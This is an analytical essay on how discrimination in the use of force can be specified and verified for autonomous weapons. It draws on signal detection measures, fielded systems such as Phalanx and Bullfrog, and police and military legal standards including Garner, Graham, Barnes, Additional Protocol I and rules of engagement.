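# Specifying and verifying discrimination for autonomous systems authorized to use force

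## What discrimination means and where machines now apply force

Discrimination, in the use of force, means telling lawful targets from everyone and everything else. The law of war calls the duty to do this distinction, and police officers have a comparable duty under different rules. For most of history, only people could discriminate. Since about 1980, navies have also had guns that pick out and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and more recently developers in Ukraine and Russia have built drones that search for a target with no radio link to a pilot. Anyone deciding whether to authorize such a weapon has to ask how well it discriminates.

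Suppose a patrol is crossing a street and a figure appears at an upstairs window, holding something long and dark. A soldier in the patrol, or a robot travelling with it, has to work out what the object is (a rifle, a broom, a camera with a long lens), who is holding it and what that person is about to do. Even after getting these facts right, the soldier or robot must still determine whether the orders and the law permit a shot.

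Knowing whether a person is armed is often not enough to tell whether they are a lawful target. A detector that correctly labels a rifle has identified only the object. The person holding it could be an enemy sniper, an allied one, a resident guarding his flat, or a soldier about to throw the weapon into the street and surrender. Someone with empty hands can also be a lawful target in war, for instance an enemy soldier directing artillery by eye. A high score at recognizing weapons is therefore evidence mainly about one part of discrimination.

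### Status and conduct

The law of war allows force on the basis of a person's status or conduct. An army may attack enemy soldiers because of their status, even while they sleep in barracks. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Police officers, who face no enemy army, may shoot only because of what a person is doing or is about to do, under legal tests that vary by country. Military rules of engagement (a command's orders on when, where and against whom its forces may use force) often add hostile intent as a ground for force, meaning signs that someone is about to attack.

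Status is easier to sense than conduct, at least for equipment. A tank has a shape, heat pattern and radar return that persist whether or not the crew is doing anything, and engineers can collect thousands of images of it beforehand. Conduct unfolds over a second or two and has no fixed appearance. A person's arm follows much the same path when raising a phone as when raising a pistol, and what the movement means depends on what came before it, such as a shouted order, a chase, or whether the person had noticed the patrol. No sensor can detect intent directly, so an observer has to infer it.

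Some of the examples from which a machine would learn are also hard to label. Anyone can check later whether a photograph shows a tank, but once somebody has shot a man reaching into his jacket, it is often impossible to establish whether he was about to attack, because the shot stopped him before his actions could show it.

A person's status is still hard to determine. Many fighters wear no uniform, and a system built to find them may rely on whatever features it can measure. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites the State of Palestine's 2023 warning to a United Nations expert group that a system might "associate all military-aged males with combatancy". Such a system would use age and sex as a proxy for membership of an armed force, and it would fire at civilians while working as designed. Even a uniformed soldier is no longer a lawful target once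 he surrenders or his wounds put him out of the fight, so a rule about status also requires some assessment of conduct.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most governments and campaigners use some version of the same definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and model it on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American work on these weapons. Under this definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can fire without the operator's input. People in the field describe such a supervisor as "on the loop", while a person "in the loop" has to approve each engagement.

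The definition does not require artificial intelligence or any ability to discriminate. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers missile interceptors and even landmines, which select whatever presses on them. Some definitions are much stricter. The British defence ministry used to reserve "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The standard definition is more useful here because it depends only on whether the weapon can fire without a person's approval, which an inspector can check.

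The American wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. Lundgren and Wood still used the 2023 text in November.

To "select" a target can mean to choose a category of target or a particular person or object. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which operators choose a category, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type, and give the weapon a target profile, the set of sensed features that stands for that category. The weapon then chooses the particular target by searching an area, comparing what its sensors detect with the profile, and engaging a match. Sari, a professor of international law, argues that the legal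 duty to verify a target applies to the particular person or object, so operators cannot fully discharge it at launch. He reads the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body most closely associated with the law of war, as suggesting that they must. If Sari is right, some of the checking has to happen after the last human decision, when only the weapon is present to do it.

With a remotely operated robot, a person watches the window through the robot's camera, makes the judgement and fires. The best-known armed police robots work this way. The robot changes what the operator can see and how much danger they face, but discrimination is still done by a human. This is also true of most of what American policy calls semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that steers itself to a target an operator has already picked.

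Software that recommends targets does not itself apply force. Sari does not class such decision-support systems as weapons, since they inform a person who then acts. The usual example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built and the American military uses to combine sensor feeds and speed up decisions. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of autonomous weapons should cover any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator, whatever machine carries out the strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues more modestly that the existing terms need updating. The disagreement matters less than it seems while a human must approve each strike, but it would matter a great deal if someone removed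 that step and still classified the software as decision support.

### Four outcomes and two measures

A decision about force has four possible outcomes, however the work is divided between people and machines. Using force against a real threat or lawful target is a correct use of force, which the statistics below count as a hit. Holding back from such a target is a miss. Using force against a person or object that is neither is a false alarm, and holding back is correct restraint. These terms describe what happened but do not determine whether it was lawful, since the law often excuses a reasonable mistake.

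In a hypothetical test with 100 armed attackers and 100 harmless people, a system fires at 95 of the attackers and 20 of the harmless people.

| | Real threat (100) | No threat (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Correct use of force: 95 | False alarm: 20 |
| No force | Miss: 5 | Correct restraint: 80 |

Two different things produce these numbers. One is how well the decision-maker can tell threats from non-threats, its sensitivity. The other is how readily it treats a doubtful case as a threat, its criterion. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around the reading of radar screens, separates the two:

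d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve below which a given proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is about 1.64, and z(20%) is about −0.84. In the example, d' is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5, and c is −0.5 × (1.64 − 0.84), or about −0.4.

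The formulas assume that every case gives the decision-maker some amount of evidence that a threat is present. This amount follows a bell curve around a low average for harmless cases and another around a higher average for real threats, and d' is the distance between the two averages. The decision-maker fires whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. If the cut-off is halfway between the averages, c is 0 and the two error rates are equal. A negative c, as in the example, means that the cut-off is on the harmless side of the midpoint, so the system leans towards shooting.

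If the cut-off is raised until c is +0.4, with the same sensor and software, the hit rate falls to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 5%. Sensitivity stays the same, and so does overall accuracy, since both settings get 175 of the 200 cases right. But with the lower cut-off the system shoots 20 harmless people and misses five attackers, while with the higher one it shoots five harmless people and misses 20 attackers. A tester who published only the 87.5% accuracy figure would hide the choice that matters most to bystanders.

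Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and commanders, legislators or police chiefs should decide how many misses to accept for each false alarm avoided. Reducing both errors at once requires greater sensitivity, which may come from a better camera, a closer look or a few more seconds of observation. In software, the criterion can be an explicit number that an auditor can read, whereas a human officer's criterion has to be estimated from behaviour and may shift with fatigue or fear.

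The formulas for both measures assume that the two bell curves have the same width, which may not be true of real data. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so testers can't calculate d' for a weapon that produced no false alarms in a short trial until they run more cases or apply a correction. Neither measure depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among the people assessed, which strongly affects how many of those shot are harmless.

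### What is in the field in late 2026

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships at close range, is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon in service and one of the oldest. It first went aboard an American ship, the USS Coral Sea, in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Sari notes that more than twenty other states have adopted it, and that such systems have mostly faced targets that are military by nature, in places where civilians are largely absent. This largely explains why navies have been willing to rely on them, since few harmless objects fly at a warship the way a missile does. A newer version can also counter drones and small, fast boats, though the Navy's description of the fully automatic sequence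 mentions only missiles and fast aircraft. Speedboats are harder to identify as military targets because smugglers, fishermen and attackers may all use the same kind.

Bullfrog, from the American company Allen Control Systems, uses cameras and computer vision to aim a machine gun at drones. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reported the company's announcement in July that the Marine Corps had chosen it for a vehicle-mounted air-defence system, and that the Army and Navy already use it. It is unclear whether Bullfrog is an autonomous weapon. JURIST counts it as one, and Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls it fully autonomous with a human on the loop. But TechSpot reports that the gun finds and tracks a target and then presents it to an operator, who, according to the maker,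 must give the command to fire. Mathews (2025) had earlier described the same arrangement.

The more specific account has an operator approving each shot. On that account, Bullfrog, as its maker describes its use, does not meet the standard definition, because automatic aiming alone is not enough. If Sengupta is also right about what the equipment can do, a change of settings might move the same gun in or out of the category. Human approval could also be a weak check in practice. TechSpot observes that the operator may have to decide under pressure, relying largely on what the software has picked out. It also describes company footage in which the gun switches from aerial objects to ground targets, with no visible software safeguard against selecting people.

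Evidence for autonomous attacks on soldiers is weaker. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts a report, public since June, of a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck with no person involved in the final decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died. The only source for the claim is the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, also presents it as an arms maker's assertion. Drones that fly without a link may leave no video or operator log, so the claim may never be independently confirmed.

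Even taken at face value, the test provides little evidence about discrimination. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for the attack. By his description, people chose an area where they expected to find only enemies, so the test doesn't show that the drones could have spared a medic or a farmer who happened to be there. A false-alarm rate can't be measured where nobody harmless is present.

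A Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the New York Times's finding that an AI-guided drone heading for propane tanks at a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that forensic analysis found the drone was flying without any link to an operator and steering with a commercial Nvidia chip. The operators had picked the category of target beforehand, and they were responsible for judging whether a petrol station's tanks were a lawful target. On this account, the three people died because the drone failed to clear a building, not because it mistook them for a target. A test that measured only how well the drone recognized propane tanks would have missed this danger.

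## How police and military rules on force are written

Police and military rules on force differ, but most have the same five parts. They specify who may use force, what triggers its use, what evidence is enough, what the officer or soldier must try first, and what is always prohibited.

The terms in these parts differ in how much judgement they need. Measurable terms, such as a distance or the firing of a warning shot, can be checked with an instrument or a record. Inferable terms, such as a plan to attack, describe facts that nobody can observe directly but that people can estimate from signs and sometimes confirm later. Evaluative terms, such as "reasonable" or "excessive", require someone to weigh competing considerations, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether the term applies.

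### Fleeing felons and dangerous suspects

The U.S. Supreme Court changed American law on police shootings in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). On the night of 3 October 1974, Elton Hymon, a Memphis police officer answering a call about a break-in, saw someone run across a back yard and stop at a high fence. He could see the suspect's face and hands by flashlight, saw no sign of a weapon, and was "reasonably sure" that the suspect was unarmed. Hymon called out "police, halt". When the suspect started to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. The suspect, Edward Garner, was 15 and was carrying ten dollars and a purse taken from the house.

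Tennessee law let officers use "all the necessary means" to arrest a suspected felon who fled after a warning, and burglary was a felony. Hymon correctly identified a fleeing felony suspect, but he had no reason to think the suspect was dangerous. The shooting therefore counts as a false alarm if the law lets officers shoot only dangerous people, but not if it lets them shoot any fleeing felony suspect.

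The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that shooting a suspect is a "seizure" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It based its rule on how dangerous the suspect is. An officer may use deadly force to stop an escape only if it is necessary and there is probable cause to believe that the suspect presents a significant danger of killing or seriously injuring someone. Probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to that belief. The danger requirement is met if the suspect threatens the officer with a weapon, or if the officer has probable cause to believe that the suspect committed a crime involving actual or threatened serious physical harm. The officer must also give a warning where feasible.

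Tennessee and the city of Memphis objected that a narrower rule on deadly force would demand "impossible, split-second evaluations of unknowable facts". The U.S. Supreme Court replied that police already make judgements of this kind, and that the old line between felonies and lesser crimes was at least as hard to apply. An officer chasing a burglar cannot know exactly what the stolen goods are worth or whether this is a first offence. Someone could check both in records later, so an officer may be unable to apply a term at the scene even if it can be measured afterwards. The Court also noted that 86.8% of departmental and municipal policies already prohibited deadly force against a suspect simply for being a felon, which suggested that police could work under a narrower rule.

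The justices disagreed about how dangerous burglars are, but their figures do not conflict. The majority noted that only 3.8% of burglaries between 1973 and 1982 involved violent crime. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, replied that this still meant 2.8 million violent crimes, and that burglars committed three-fifths of rapes in the home. The majority's figure is more useful to an officer looking at one burglar, because it estimates how likely that burglar is to be violent. O'Connor's second figure is the share of rapes in the home that burglars commit, which can be high even when few burglars are violent.

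She also criticized the majority's drafting. She wrote that officers had no guidance on which objects, "ranging from guns to knives to baseball bats to rope", would justify deadly force, and that the majority had not listed what else could make a suspect threatening enough.

### Reasonableness and its time window

Four years later, in *Graham v. Connor*, the same court set the general test for force during an arrest or stop. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, had hurried into a shop and straight out again, and an officer named Connor suspected a theft. The stop left Graham with a broken foot and other injuries. The Court held that judges must ask whether the force was objectively reasonable, considering the severity of the crime, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to anyone, and whether he was actively resisting arrest or trying to flee. It did not weight these factors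 or present them as a complete list.

Judges must also put themselves in the place of a reasonable officer who was there, without using "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". According to training material from the US Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC), the real officer's beliefs are irrelevant, whether good or bad. The test is whether a reasonable officer with the same facts could have thought Graham was a shoplifter, not whether Connor honestly thought so. Sincere panic is therefore no defence if the fear was unreasonable. A shooting is also not unlawful merely because the "gun" turned out to be a phone.

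*Graham* left room for argument about how much of an encounter a judge should consider. Several federal appeals courts considered only the moment when the officer perceived a threat. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Barnes had no licence with him and rummaged through papers, and Felix told him several times to stop "digging around". When Felix ordered him out of the car, Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition back on. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and shouted twice at Barnes not to move. With his head above the roof and no view of the interior, he then fired two shots inside, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the sill, and the car moved for about five seconds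 in all.

The lower courts considered only those two seconds. An officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life, so under their rule the shooting was lawful. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, added separately that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider the whole encounter.

All nine justices rejected the rule. Justice Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events can show why a reasonable officer would see an ambiguous movement as threatening or as innocent. She gave the example of *Plumhoff v. Rickard*, decided in 2014, in which police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. The car might have looked harmless in isolation, but the driver had just led police on a chase of more than five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, and was still trying to escape. Three other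 federal appeals courts had also used the rejected test, according to *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Fifth Circuit's "Moment of the Threat" Doctrine*, by Weil, a law firm that filed a brief supporting Barnes.

The justices did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger, such as Felix's jump onto the sill, counts against him. They sent the case back to the lower courts. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the result but stressed that an officer has no safe choice when a driver pulls away. Letting the driver go, chasing the car, shooting at its tires and holding on to it all put someone at risk.

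### A stricter standard and one department's rules

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) set a stricter standard for police. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only if those means fail or show no promise. They may fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only to meet an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger. They may kill intentionally only when that is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The UN text requires a fleeing suspect to be dangerous now, whereas under *Garner* good evidence of a past violent crime can be enough to justify shooting.

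The UN text is also more exact about warnings. Officers must identify themselves and give a warning, with enough time for the person to heed it. They may skip this if it would unduly endanger them, risk death or serious harm to others, or be clearly inappropriate or pointless. These exceptions are more specific than the single word "feasible", though applying "unduly" and "clearly" still takes judgement. The principles are not a treaty, but according to Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law.

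Police officers generally work from their department's written policy rather than from court opinions, and that policy can be stricter than the constitution and much more concrete. *An Assessment of Deadly Force in the Philadelphia Police Department* (Fachner and Carter, 2015) examined one such policy for the US Department of Justice. Philadelphia's Directive 10, revised in May 2014, allowed deadly force only when officers had probable cause to believe that they must protect someone from imminent death or serious bodily injury, and only until that danger ended.

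The directive also contained nine outright prohibitions. Officers could not fire warning shots, shoot from a moving vehicle, shoot to defend property, use a gun as a club or cock a revolver. They could not draw a gun without reasonably believing that there might be a deadly threat, or shoot at a fleeing person who presented no such threat. They could not shoot at a vehicle unless its occupants were firing at officers. And they could not create the need for deadly force through "overly aggressive, unnecessary, or improper actions", a prohibition that addresses roughly the question the Supreme Court left open in *Barnes*. Because nobody in the car was shooting, a Philadelphia officer who fired Felix's shots would have broken the directive's rule on shooting at vehicles, whether or not a court found the force constitutional.

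Other parts of the directive were much looser. It defined "imminent" as "threatening, likely and unavoidable", which Fachner and Carter called vague. Read literally, the definition also defeats the purpose of the rule, since no shot can prevent an unavoidable injury. A chart matched levels of force to a suspect's behaviour using undefined labels such as "noncompliant". By the chart alone, an officer could use an electronic stun weapon on someone who was only passively resisting, which the assessors considered completely inappropriate. A second policy, Directive 22, had a different chart.

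Officers had meanwhile settled on a simpler rule, "in fear for my life", which was the phrase the assessors heard most often in interviews about deadly force. Yet the word "fear" does not appear in Directive 10, and *Graham* makes an officer's private state of mind irrelevant. Training did little to correct this, and only one of the 20 questions on the annual firearms exam concerned deadly force.

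What counts as a last resort also depends on what an officer is carrying. A rule that officers must try lesser means requires little of someone who has only a pistol. Fachner and Carter looked at 948 incidents between 2007 and 2013 in which Philadelphia officers used force against people who were armed or had fired a gun. As the department issued more stun weapons, officers generally became less likely to use deadly force. Other things also changed in those years, so the trend is only suggestive.

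### The law of war on targets and doubt

The most detailed treaty rules on discrimination for armies are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Most states have joined it, but the United States has not. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

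Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to one of the listed categories of fighters. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer loses protection while laying a roadside bomb, but lawyers disagree about exactly when he regains it after walking away.

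Under Article 52, an object may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The propane tanks that the Russian drone was approaching in Zaporizhzhia would have to meet both conditions on the day of the strike. A stored image of a tank cannot establish that, because it depends on who is using the fuel. If there is doubt about whether something normally civilian, such as a house or a school, is in military use, attackers must presume that it is not.

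The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1995), a restatement of naval law by a group of experts, explains how a similar presumption works for ships and aircraft that appear to be exempt from attack. The presumption applies only in case of doubt, and a force can rebut it by showing that the vessel is more likely than not ("on a balance of probabilities") contributing effectively to military action. According to the manual, the rule of doubt also implies a duty to gather and assess information before attacking, so a commander who has not done this cannot claim to have no doubts.

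Article 57 sets out what that duty requires of anyone who plans or decides on an attack. They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They may not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and must warn civilians whom the attack may affect unless circumstances do not permit.

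The word "feasible" is deliberately open. Several governments, including Britain's, declared on joining the treaty that they understood the word to mean what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The treaty had to bind armies with very different equipment, in situations from a planned air raid to an ambush. A fixed list of checks would have been impossible for a platoon under fire or far too easy for an air force with hours to prepare. Because the word is open, the duty grows with the attacker's means. A unit whose drone can watch a house for another ten minutes can feasibly learn more than one with binoculars, so it has to do more.

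### What rules of engagement add

Soldiers rarely apply the Protocol directly. They act under rules of engagement, which combine the law with their government's policy and the needs of the mission. These rules are usually classified during real operations, so the best public guide is a model text. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) compiled one, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, for the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, drawing on military experience from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States.

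Rules of engagement can restrict force more than the law does, but they can't permit anything the law forbids. For example, a government might accept less harm to civilians than the law allows. The rules are binding orders in some countries and guidance in others. Cole and colleagues list numbered permissions and prohibitions for drafters to choose from, many with a blank marked "SPECIFY" for a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct. A rule can also be reserved, which means troops may use it only after a named level of command approves. If the orders don't mention an action, commanders must assume they may take it only to defend themselves and their unit.

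Under the handbook, troops may use force in self-defence against a hostile act, meaning an attack, or demonstrated hostile intent. Higher command may issue indicators of both for a particular mission. If time permits, troops should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw or stop. They may use force only if peaceful alternatives have run out, are unavailable or seem insufficient, and generally only for as long as the hostile act or intent continues. The force must also be proportional, which in self-defence means no more than the situation requires. In the law of war, proportionality refers to weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so using the term in a rule without saying which meaning applies can cause confusion.

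Some governments treat the triggers of hostile act and hostile intent as part of self-defence, while others treat them as part of accomplishing the mission. Cole and colleagues therefore offer multiple, often inconsistent options, and advise allies to tell each other about differences they cannot resolve.

Positive identification requires a soldier to be certain enough, before engaging, that the person or object is a lawful target. The soldier's orders set the required level of certainty, which differs between countries. What the soldier has to identify depends on the ground for using force. A soldier attacking a member of an enemy force must establish that the person belongs to it, while a soldier responding to a hostile act must establish who is attacking and may never learn which side the attacker belongs to.

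### The rules side by side

The table breaks each rule into its parts and marks the main terms as measurable (M), inferable (I) or evaluative (E).

| Rule | Who may act | What triggers force | What evidence counts | What to try first | What is forbidden outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court, *Garner* | Police officer (M) | Fleeing suspect who poses a significant (E) threat of death or serious injury (I) | Probable cause (E) | Warning (M) where feasible (E) | Shooting an unarmed, non-dangerous suspect to stop an escape (I) |
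| U.S. Supreme Court, *Barnes*, applying *Graham* | Police officer (M) | No single trigger: severity of crime (E), immediate threat (I), resistance or flight (I) | Facts known to the officer, including earlier events, as a reasonable officer would see them (E) | No fixed step; a warning (M) can count in the officer's favour | No listed acts; unreasonable force in general (E) |
| United Nations, firearms | Law enforcement official (M) | Imminent threat of death or serious injury (I); grave threat to life (E) | No stated standard of proof | Non-violent means with any promise of working (I); warning (M) with sufficient time (E) | Intentional killing unless strictly unavoidable to protect life (E) |
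| Philadelphia Directive 10 | Philadelphia officer (M) | Imminent death or serious bodily injury (I) | Facts supporting an objectively reasonable belief (E) | Lesser force, if reasonable (E); verbal warning (M) if feasible (E) | Warning shots (M); firing from a moving vehicle (M); firing at a vehicle whose occupants are not shooting (M) |
| Additional Protocol I | Parties to the conflict (M) | Combatant status (I); direct part in hostilities (I); military objective (I and E) | Everything feasible to verify (E); civilian status in case of doubt (E) | Feasible precautions (E); advance warning (M) if circumstances permit (E) | Attacks directed at civilians (I); excessive civilian harm (E) |
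| Cole and colleagues, model rules | Forces under the orders (M), sometimes after approval by a named commander (M) | Hostile act (I); hostile intent (I); designated enemy force (I) | Identification to the level in the orders (I); mission-specific indicators (M or I) | Peaceful alternatives (E); warning (M) if time permits (E) | Actions beyond self-defence that the orders do not authorize (M); use outside set ranges or weapon types (M) |

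Some of these labels are debatable. A hostile act is close to measurable when a missile is in the air, but observers have to infer it when a single shot is fired in a town. The measurable terms are still concentrated at the two ends of the table, which cover who may act and what is prohibited outright. Nearly all the triggers are inferable, and most of the evidence standards are evaluative.

Most of the precise prohibitions concern the shooter's own conduct, such as where the officer stood or whether the gun had a target, which a camera or logbook can record. The trigger, meaning the condition that permits force, is less precise because it concerns someone else's identity, plans or capacity to do harm, and adding more prohibitions does not make it more precise.

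### What open terms buy and what they cost

American judges have refused to reduce reasonableness to a list. In *Barnes*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier statement that there is no "easy-to-apply legal test" or "on/off switch" for police force, and that courts must instead "slosh" their way through the facts. Their experience with clearer rules helps to explain why. Tennessee's fairly clear statute authorized the killing of a boy whom the officer believed to be unarmed, and the even clearer moment-of-threat rule kept judges from considering how another officer came to be hanging off a car.

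Rules written in fixed terms also become outdated as circumstances change. The common-law rule on fleeing felons arose when nearly every felony carried the death penalty and officers could rarely kill a suspect except in a hand-to-hand struggle. By 1985 few crimes were capital, legislatures had turned many lesser offences into felonies, and police carried handguns that could kill a suspect from across a yard. The same wording therefore had a far harsher effect. Terms like "reasonable" and "feasible" can accommodate such changes without a new statute or treaty.

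Under an open standard, people learn where the limit lies only after someone has crossed it, as O'Connor warned. Courts can also apply the standard inconsistently. Before 2025, whether a court would consider the minutes before an American police shooting depended partly on where in the country it happened. *Rethinking Hindsight*, an article written before *Barnes*, urged all federal courts to adopt the broader reading of *Graham* already in use in two western circuits. People who have to act in two seconds will also replace an open standard with something shorter, as Philadelphia's officers did. Open terms are also hard to audit. An inspector can count warning shots, but someone has to judge each shooting before the unreasonable ones can be counted.

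The usual compromise is to keep the general standard open-ended and add precise limits under it. Philadelphia added nine prohibitions, and the Sanremo handbook leaves blanks for a commander to fill in for each mission. These limits reflect local choices more than settled knowledge about what is safe. Philadelphia banned all warning shots, for example, while the Sanremo handbook includes a series of optional rules for them.

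Precise limits can also fail, usually in cases the drafter did not foresee. Philadelphia's 2014 rule banned shooting at vehicles unless an occupant was firing at officers. Taken literally, it would have forbidden an officer to shoot a driver who was running down a crowd if no one in the vehicle was firing. In his *Barnes* opinion, Justice Kavanaugh mentioned the 2025 New Year's attack in New Orleans, in which a driver used his vehicle as a weapon.

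## Self-defence rules and a machine with no life to defend

In most American jurisdictions, police officers may shoot someone before seeing a weapon, provided they reasonably believe that an attack is imminent. Trainers read "imminent" broadly. Page (2023), in *Defensive Killing by Police*, quotes a handbook by two career FBI agents, Urey Patrick and John Hall, who define an imminent danger as one that "could happen at any moment". In *Thompson v. Hubbard* (2001), a federal appeals court similarly held that when a fleeing suspect turns and moves as though to draw a gun, an officer need not wait until he "sets eyes upon the weapon".

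The reason is that once a gun is visible, its owner may be ready to fire, and an officer who only then begins to react may die. The argument depends on how quickly people shoot and how quickly others respond, and researchers have measured both.

### The reaction-time experiment

Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011), in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, staged gunfights with wax marking rounds in the classrooms of an abandoned school. They found that a suspect with a lowered gun needed about 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, and an officer who was already aiming needed about 380 to respond. Writers on police shootings often cite these figures. Heusler and Sutter (2022), in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, use them to show why officers must learn to anticipate attacks.

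Thirty people, nearly all criminal justice students, played suspects, and twenty-four people from a tactical police conference played officers. Each pair stood ten feet apart. The suspect held a pistol pointing either at the floor or at his or her own head, and the officer turned round with his gun already aimed and ordered the suspect to put the weapon down. Four in five suspects were told to shoot at any time after the first command, and the rest surrendered. The researchers then counted the video frames from the first movement of the suspect's gun hand to each shot.

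Across 159 usable exchanges, suspects fired after 0.38 seconds on average and officers after 0.39. The better-known averages of 0.36 and 0.38 seconds are for trials in which the suspect's gun started low. The overall difference was not statistically significant, so the two were roughly tied. Suspects fired first in 49% of exchanges, officers fired first in 39%, and they fired together in 12%. Even a tie is dangerous for the officer, since suspects hit their opponent about half the time. Blair and colleagues expected officers to be slower in real encounters, because those in the experiment were experienced, stood in well-lit rooms and knew that they would meet armed people.

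The officer spends most of the delay deciding. Blair and colleagues describe earlier tests in Tempe, Arizona, in which officers took 0.31 seconds to fire when a light came on, and moving the finger took only 0.08 seconds of that. When officers had to interpret several lights, the time rose to 0.56 seconds, 9% of officers shot when they should not have, and 4% failed to shoot when they should have.

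The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one trainers make. The suspect's gun was in plain view throughout, so nobody had to work out whether a hand was reaching for a pistol or a wallet, and most suspects attacked because the researchers had told them to. The results show how dangerous it is to wait if an attack is coming. But a rule on when to shoot must also take into account how often a person with a lowered gun, or a hand in a pocket, is about to attack, and the experiment gives no estimate of that.

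Blair and colleagues thought it would be reasonable, under the *Graham* test, for an officer without cover to shoot a suspect who stood ten feet away and ignored repeated orders to put down his gun. But they rejected the policy "shoot everyone with a gun" and urged officers to use distance and cover to avoid that position. Police1, a news site for officers, led with the conclusion that such a shooting would be reasonable. In NCJA's *Two men fatally shot while pointing weapons down raise questions*, the former Atlanta police chief Rodney Bryant says that some departments take from the research the officer's time disadvantage, while others stress backing up and de-escalating.

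### When an ambiguous gesture is enough

Page, a philosopher, accepts that action usually beats reaction but denies that this settles what the rule should be. She looks at "uncertain threats", movements that could be the start of a lethal attack but are weaker evidence of one than a raised gun. Officers sometimes misread such movements and kill unarmed people. Page argues that these mistakes alone don't make it wrong to have a rule that allows officers to shoot, because only a ban on self-defence would prevent all mistakes of this kind.

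Page thinks such a rule is justified during a violent crime, provided that officers know about the crime and don't merely suspect it. In her example, police arrive at a bank knowing that a robber has already shot a teller. They order him to raise his hands, and he moves them towards his waistband. His earlier violence makes it more likely that he is reaching for a gun, and makes it fair that he bears more of the risk of a mistake than an innocent person would. If customers are in his line of fire, several people could die if the officers wait. Page would still not excuse every such shooting.

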